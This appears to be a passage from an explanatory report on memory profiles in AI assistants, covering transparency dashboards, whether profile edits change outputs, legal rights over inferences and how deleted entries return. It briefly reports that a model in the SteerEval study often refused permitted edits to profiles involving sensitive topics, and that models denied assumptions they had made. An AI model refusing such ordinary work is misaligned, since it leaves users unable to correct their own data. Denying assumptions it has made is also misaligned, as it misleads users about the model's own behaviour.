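The survey asked about the list as a whole. *Quantity vs. Quality* (Bashir, Farooq and colleagues, 2019) asked 220 people in the United States and Pakistan about individual interests from their advertising profiles. They were strongly interested in only 27% of them. Some of the rest were probably mild interests rather than mistakes, but the result suggests that people can recognise themselves in a list even when many of its items reveal little about them, so an overall rating of a profile is a weak test of its individual entries.

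Some of the profiles were also too long to check. Facebook listed an average of 524 interests per person, and BlueKai, a data broker, listed 422. At five seconds per interest, checking Facebook's list would take about 44 minutes. Google's average of 42 was more manageable, but earlier audits cited by Bashir and colleagues found that Google appeared to infer sensitive attributes it left off its page.

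Showing people more about how they are tracked can improve their understanding of it. In *Oh, the Places You've Been!*, Weinshel, Wei and colleagues (2019) had 425 people use one of six versions of a browser extension for a week. The extension recorded and displayed which companies tracked them and what topics they had read about. Afterwards, the participants had a more accurate idea of how much tracking took place and intended to protect their privacy, though an intention is weaker evidence than a changed setting.

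*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen et al., 2024) applies a similar idea to a chatbot. Its prototype, TalkTuner, uses probes to infer how an open language model represents the user's age, gender, education and wealth. It displays these estimates beside the conversation as they change, and the user can alter them to see how the answers change. People who tried it appreciated seeing the estimates, used them to expose biased answers and felt more in control.

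A dashboard like this can reveal assumptions that never become profile entries, such as those that models denied making when Neplenbroek and colleagues asked directly. But the display shows only a probe's estimate of the model's assumptions, which may be wrong. The dashboard also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which users of commercial assistants do not have.

Users seem to want to see the evidence for a stored memory as well as the conclusion. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, participants often had to work out how an inference could have come from their chats. Source labels would save them this work. The labels would be especially useful for inferences because users can easily spot a wrong fact they stated but may not notice a wrong assumption, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out.

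### Whether an edit changes the result

Correcting a profile is useful only if it changes what the system does. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tested whether editing a profile changes film recommendations. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote a profile of each user from 50 films they had rated. The researchers then edited the profile to request more or less of something, for example by adding that the user does not want to see films where the dog dies. The same model scored 100 films before and after the edit.

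Half of the 100 films had the feature in question and half did not. The researchers measured how highly the films with the feature ranked:

score = pairs in which the film with the feature ranks higher ÷ all pairs

Pairing each of the 50 films that have the feature with each of the 50 that don't makes 2,500 pairs. A score of 0.5 means the feature has no effect on the ranking. The table shows the average change in the score over 94 features (19 genres and 75 content warnings). A successful edit raises the score when the user wants more of the feature and lowers it when the user wants less.

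| Method | User wants more | User wants less |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence added to the profile | +0.048 | −0.027 |
| Whole profile rewritten by the model | +0.059 | −0.038 |
| One sentence added, films ranked by embeddings | +0.064 | +0.047 |
| One sentence added, films labelled with the feature | +0.130 | −0.168 |

Most edits moved the films in the right direction, but not very far. Adding a sentence to request less of something reversed, on balance, the order of only about 67 of the 2,500 pairs, and about three for films where the dog dies.

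The last row helps explain why. When each film's description stated whether it had the feature, the same request for less of it had about six times the effect. The model had mostly understood the request but didn't know which films it applied to. A newer, larger model would probably know more about the films, but an assistant asked to avoid a subject could similarly fail to recognise it in a new question.

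A system that used embeddings to rank films by how closely they matched the profile gave users more of what they had asked to avoid. Zhou and colleagues suspect that mentioning a subject, even to reject it, brings the profile closer to films about it. The same could happen in a memory system that searches by embeddings, as Mem0 does. If Maya corrected her profile by adding "does not have a child", a question about children could bring up both that entry and the old one. The software should therefore delete or replace the wrong entry instead of adding one that contradicts it.

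Rewriting the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence, perhaps because it removed old text that conflicted with the request. But the researchers had to exclude 53 content warnings because the model often refused to make the edit or misunderstood it. Many of these warnings concerned prejudice, graphic scenes or mental health. A user who wants to correct a sensitive entry could run into the same refusals, so an assistant should let people edit the text themselves as well as ask the model to change it.

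### People who never look

The most practical objection to a visible profile is that few people will read it. Most Facebook users in the Pew survey didn't know their list existed, and only about nine of Tutor's 113 students checked what it had included or left out. A company might then use the page as an excuse to store more, arguing that users can always remove what they dislike.

The profile page can still help people who never open it. Willison found the oddities in his ChatGPT profile by inspecting his own account, and Dash and colleagues were able to audit thousands of entries because users could request their files. Researchers and journalists can discover a fault that affects many people by examining only some profiles, but those profiles must be complete.

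The low numbers are also a reason for a company to inform users when the assistant stores something. Jarin and colleagues suggest a short notice at that point, giving the kind of information, its purpose and how long it will be kept. Notices for every minor preference would soon annoy users, who would learn to ignore them, so the assistant could reserve notices for inferences and sensitive facts. Decisions about what to store still have to be sound without the user's help, because users will never see most of the errors in their profiles.

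A partial page has a worse flaw, because it may falsely reassure someone who does check it. If Maya's memory summary listed only her job and her trip, she could reasonably conclude that the assistant had forgotten her separation. A warning that the summary may be incomplete is honest, but it gives her no way to find what is missing.

The company could show users the exact text it gives the model, with a readable summary at the top and the full set of entries below. The user and the assistant would then rely on the same text, as Radlinski and colleagues proposed for recommender systems. This is harder when the assistant also searches old chats, because it can retrieve details that aren't in the profile. It should then show the retrieved passages with its answer.

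A complete page also exposes everything to anyone who picks up the user's phone. A partner could read about the separation or the brother's diagnosis in seconds instead of searching months of chats. Jarin and colleagues suggest a password or PIN for the most sensitive entries. This would help, but offers little protection from someone who can pressure the user into unlocking them. Leaving such entries out of the profile protects the user in both cases.

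### Users who flatter themselves

People may also use corrections to make themselves look better. Researchers have studied this with open learner models, which show students a teaching program's estimate of what they know. In *Accuracy of a Learner's Edits, to Their Learner Model*, Britland had 20 engineering students answer questions about the programming language C. The program then showed each student statements about what they believed, each with a rating on a five-point scale that the student could change.

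Britland planted two errors in each student's model without telling them. One replaced something the student knew with a misconception, and the other replaced a misconception with correct knowledge. Fifteen of the 20 students at least partly corrected the error that made them look worse, but none corrected the one that made them look better. Fifteen students also left their models showing more knowledge than their answers justified. On average, the students had shown knowledge of 2.15 of the six topics, but their edited models credited them with 3.85.

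Vanity may explain these changes, but a student who saw a false statement about C may also have recognised the mistake for the first time and moved the scale to match what they now believed. The program also offered reading material on each topic, and most students opened some of it. But nobody corrected the error in their favour, so a profile that overrates its user may stay wrong even if the user reads it.

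Users can correct some entries more reliably than others. A user knows whether she has a child, so the assistant has no reason to dispute her answer. She may be a worse judge of her own skill. If she changes "is learning Python" to "is an expert in Python", the assistant may leave out an explanation she needs.

Some teaching programs therefore make the student answer more questions before they change their model of the student, and others negotiate with the student. Users would find it tiresome to be quizzed by an assistant, so it could instead store the user's description separately from the evidence, such as "describes herself as an expert in Python" and "asked how loops work in May". It should follow the user's description when choosing how much to explain, since an adult is entitled to a short answer, and explain more if the next question shows that something was unclear.

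### Labels that change how people see themselves

A profile page could also influence the person who reads it. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) reports four studies of this effect in advertising. People who believed that a company had chosen an ad because of their online behaviour adjusted their view of themselves to match what the ad implied, which in turn affected what they intended to buy. This happened only when what the ad implied plausibly fitted something they had done before.

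If profile entries work the same way, the riskiest labels are those that are partly true. Maya would dismiss "is a professional cellist" as a mistake. But if she read "is anxious by nature" after several bad weeks, she might start to believe it and describe herself that way to the assistant. The assistant would treat her words as confirmation and change the entry from an inference to a stated fact.

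Nobody seems to have tested this with assistant profiles, and an ad that implies someone is sophisticated is very different from a profile entry about their mental health. The effect could also be useful, for instance if reading "runs three times a week" encouraged someone to keep running.

A hidden label could still do harm, because the assistant's answers could reveal it. If the assistant kept offering Maya breathing exercises, she would know how it had labelled her. It is better to store what happened than a judgement about her character. Maya can check an entry such as "Said she was nervous before two flights" against her own memory and draw her own conclusion.

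### Legal rights over inferences

The GDPR in the EU and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) give people legal rights over their profiles, including many of the inferences in them. The CCPA applies to larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data.

| Right | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A copy of the personal data, including inferences, with available information about the source | Includes inferences used to create a profile of the person |
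| Correction | The company must correct inaccurate data, and the person can add a statement to incomplete data | The company must make reasonable efforts to correct inaccurate data |
| Erasure | Applies on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent or data the company no longer needs | Covers data the company collected from the person, with exceptions |

California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that the right of access includes inferences a company generates itself. The right to erasure is narrower. The company clearly collected Maya's request for a dinosaur book from her, but its own software produced the entry "has a child", so it is less clear that she could make the company delete that entry. She could still challenge it as inaccurate.

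Correction works best for facts that someone can check. A user can easily show that "lives in Seattle" is false, but a company could defend "is anxious by nature" as an opinion. Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a right to challenge unreasonable inferences, which would help, but it is not law. In practice, a company has little reason to argue, because a profile exists to help the user and an entry that the user rejects is unlikely to do that.

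Other people mentioned in the profile also have these rights. If an assistant stored the diagnosis of Maya's brother, he could have a right to see and erase it. But he doesn't know the entry exists, and the company may be unable to confirm which "brother" it describes. This is another reason to leave him out of the profile.

Erasing something from a profile should be easier than erasing it from a trained model. The UK's data protection authority, which Jarin and colleagues quote, noted in draft guidance that correcting or erasing data may require retraining or deleting the model. A company can delete a sentence from a profile, although this does not undo any training that has already used the text.

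Jarin and colleagues want regulators to confirm that existing rights of access and deletion cover assistant memory. They also propose that companies disclose all information about a user that can influence future answers, and ensure that the assistant can no longer retrieve or use anything the user has deleted. Both requirements concern the assistant's behavior, so an outside auditor could check them by asking it questions, as in this audit.

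### How a deleted entry comes back

Even a complete deletion may not last, because the software can write the same entry again from an old chat. For Maya, this could happen in four steps:

1. She finds "has a child" in her profile and deletes it.
2. The chat about the dinosaur book stays in her history.
3. The software rebuilds her profile from her past conversations.
4. The model makes the same guess from the same request, and the entry returns.

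OpenAI's help page describes how this can happen in ChatGPT. Turning memory off does not delete past chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns it back on. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. Disconnecting an app such as Gmail prevents further access but leaves any chats that already used its content.

Maya could also delete the original chat, but she would lose the book recommendation in it. She would also have to find the right chat. That is easy for a guess based on one request, but an entry such as "is often sad" might draw on 20 conversations about other subjects. Unless the entry linked to those conversations, she would have to search her history for them and couldn't be sure she had found them all.

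The software could instead keep a list of entries that it must not write again. This works well for an entry like "has a child", but for a sensitive fact, the list would preserve what the user wanted to erase. For example, "do not store that her brother has bipolar disorder" still contains the diagnosis. A safer method is to mark the original messages so that the extraction step skips them. The mark contains no information about the user, and she can still read the chat.

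This method can also fail. If Maya asks for another children's book next year, her new message will not be marked, and the software could make the same guess again. The list would prevent that, so the software needs both a list for ordinary mistakes and marks for sensitive facts. When a user deletes an entry, the assistant should ask whether the information is wrong, out of date or unwelcome. An answer of "wrong" should stop the software from making the same guess from later evidence of the same kind, while "out of date" should allow a new entry if circumstances change.

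Users should also be able to erase the original information. The assistant could list the chats, files and saved entries that contain it and offer to delete them together. ChatGPT users currently have to remove it from each place themselves.

### Moving a profile to another assistant

A user who has spent months correcting a profile may not want to start again with another company. *The Future of Personal AI*, the report of a workshop at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026), argues for memory that belongs to the user and works with several services. In one example, a pupil called Alice switches mathematics programs and gives the new one access only to her progress in mathematics and her learning preferences.

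A portable profile would make it easier to leave a company that handles memory badly. The workshop report warns that switching will become harder if a few large companies hold everyone's personal context. But it could also spread mistakes. If Maya copied a profile containing "has a child" to a second assistant and then deleted the entry from the first, the second would still have it.

The report therefore calls for a common format that separates what the user declared from what a model inferred, and records each item's source, uncertainty and period of validity. It also calls for users to be able to see and correct the inferences. No such standard exists yet. The GDPR gives people a right to take their data to another service, but this covers data they provided, which generally excludes a company's inferences about them.

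That limit is a sensible default for profiles too. The export should contain what the user stated or confirmed, with inferences offered separately for the user to review. Maya's new assistant would then learn her job and her preferences about work emails, but not a guess about her family that she had never seen. If she let the two assistants stay connected, deleting an entry from one should also delete it from the other.
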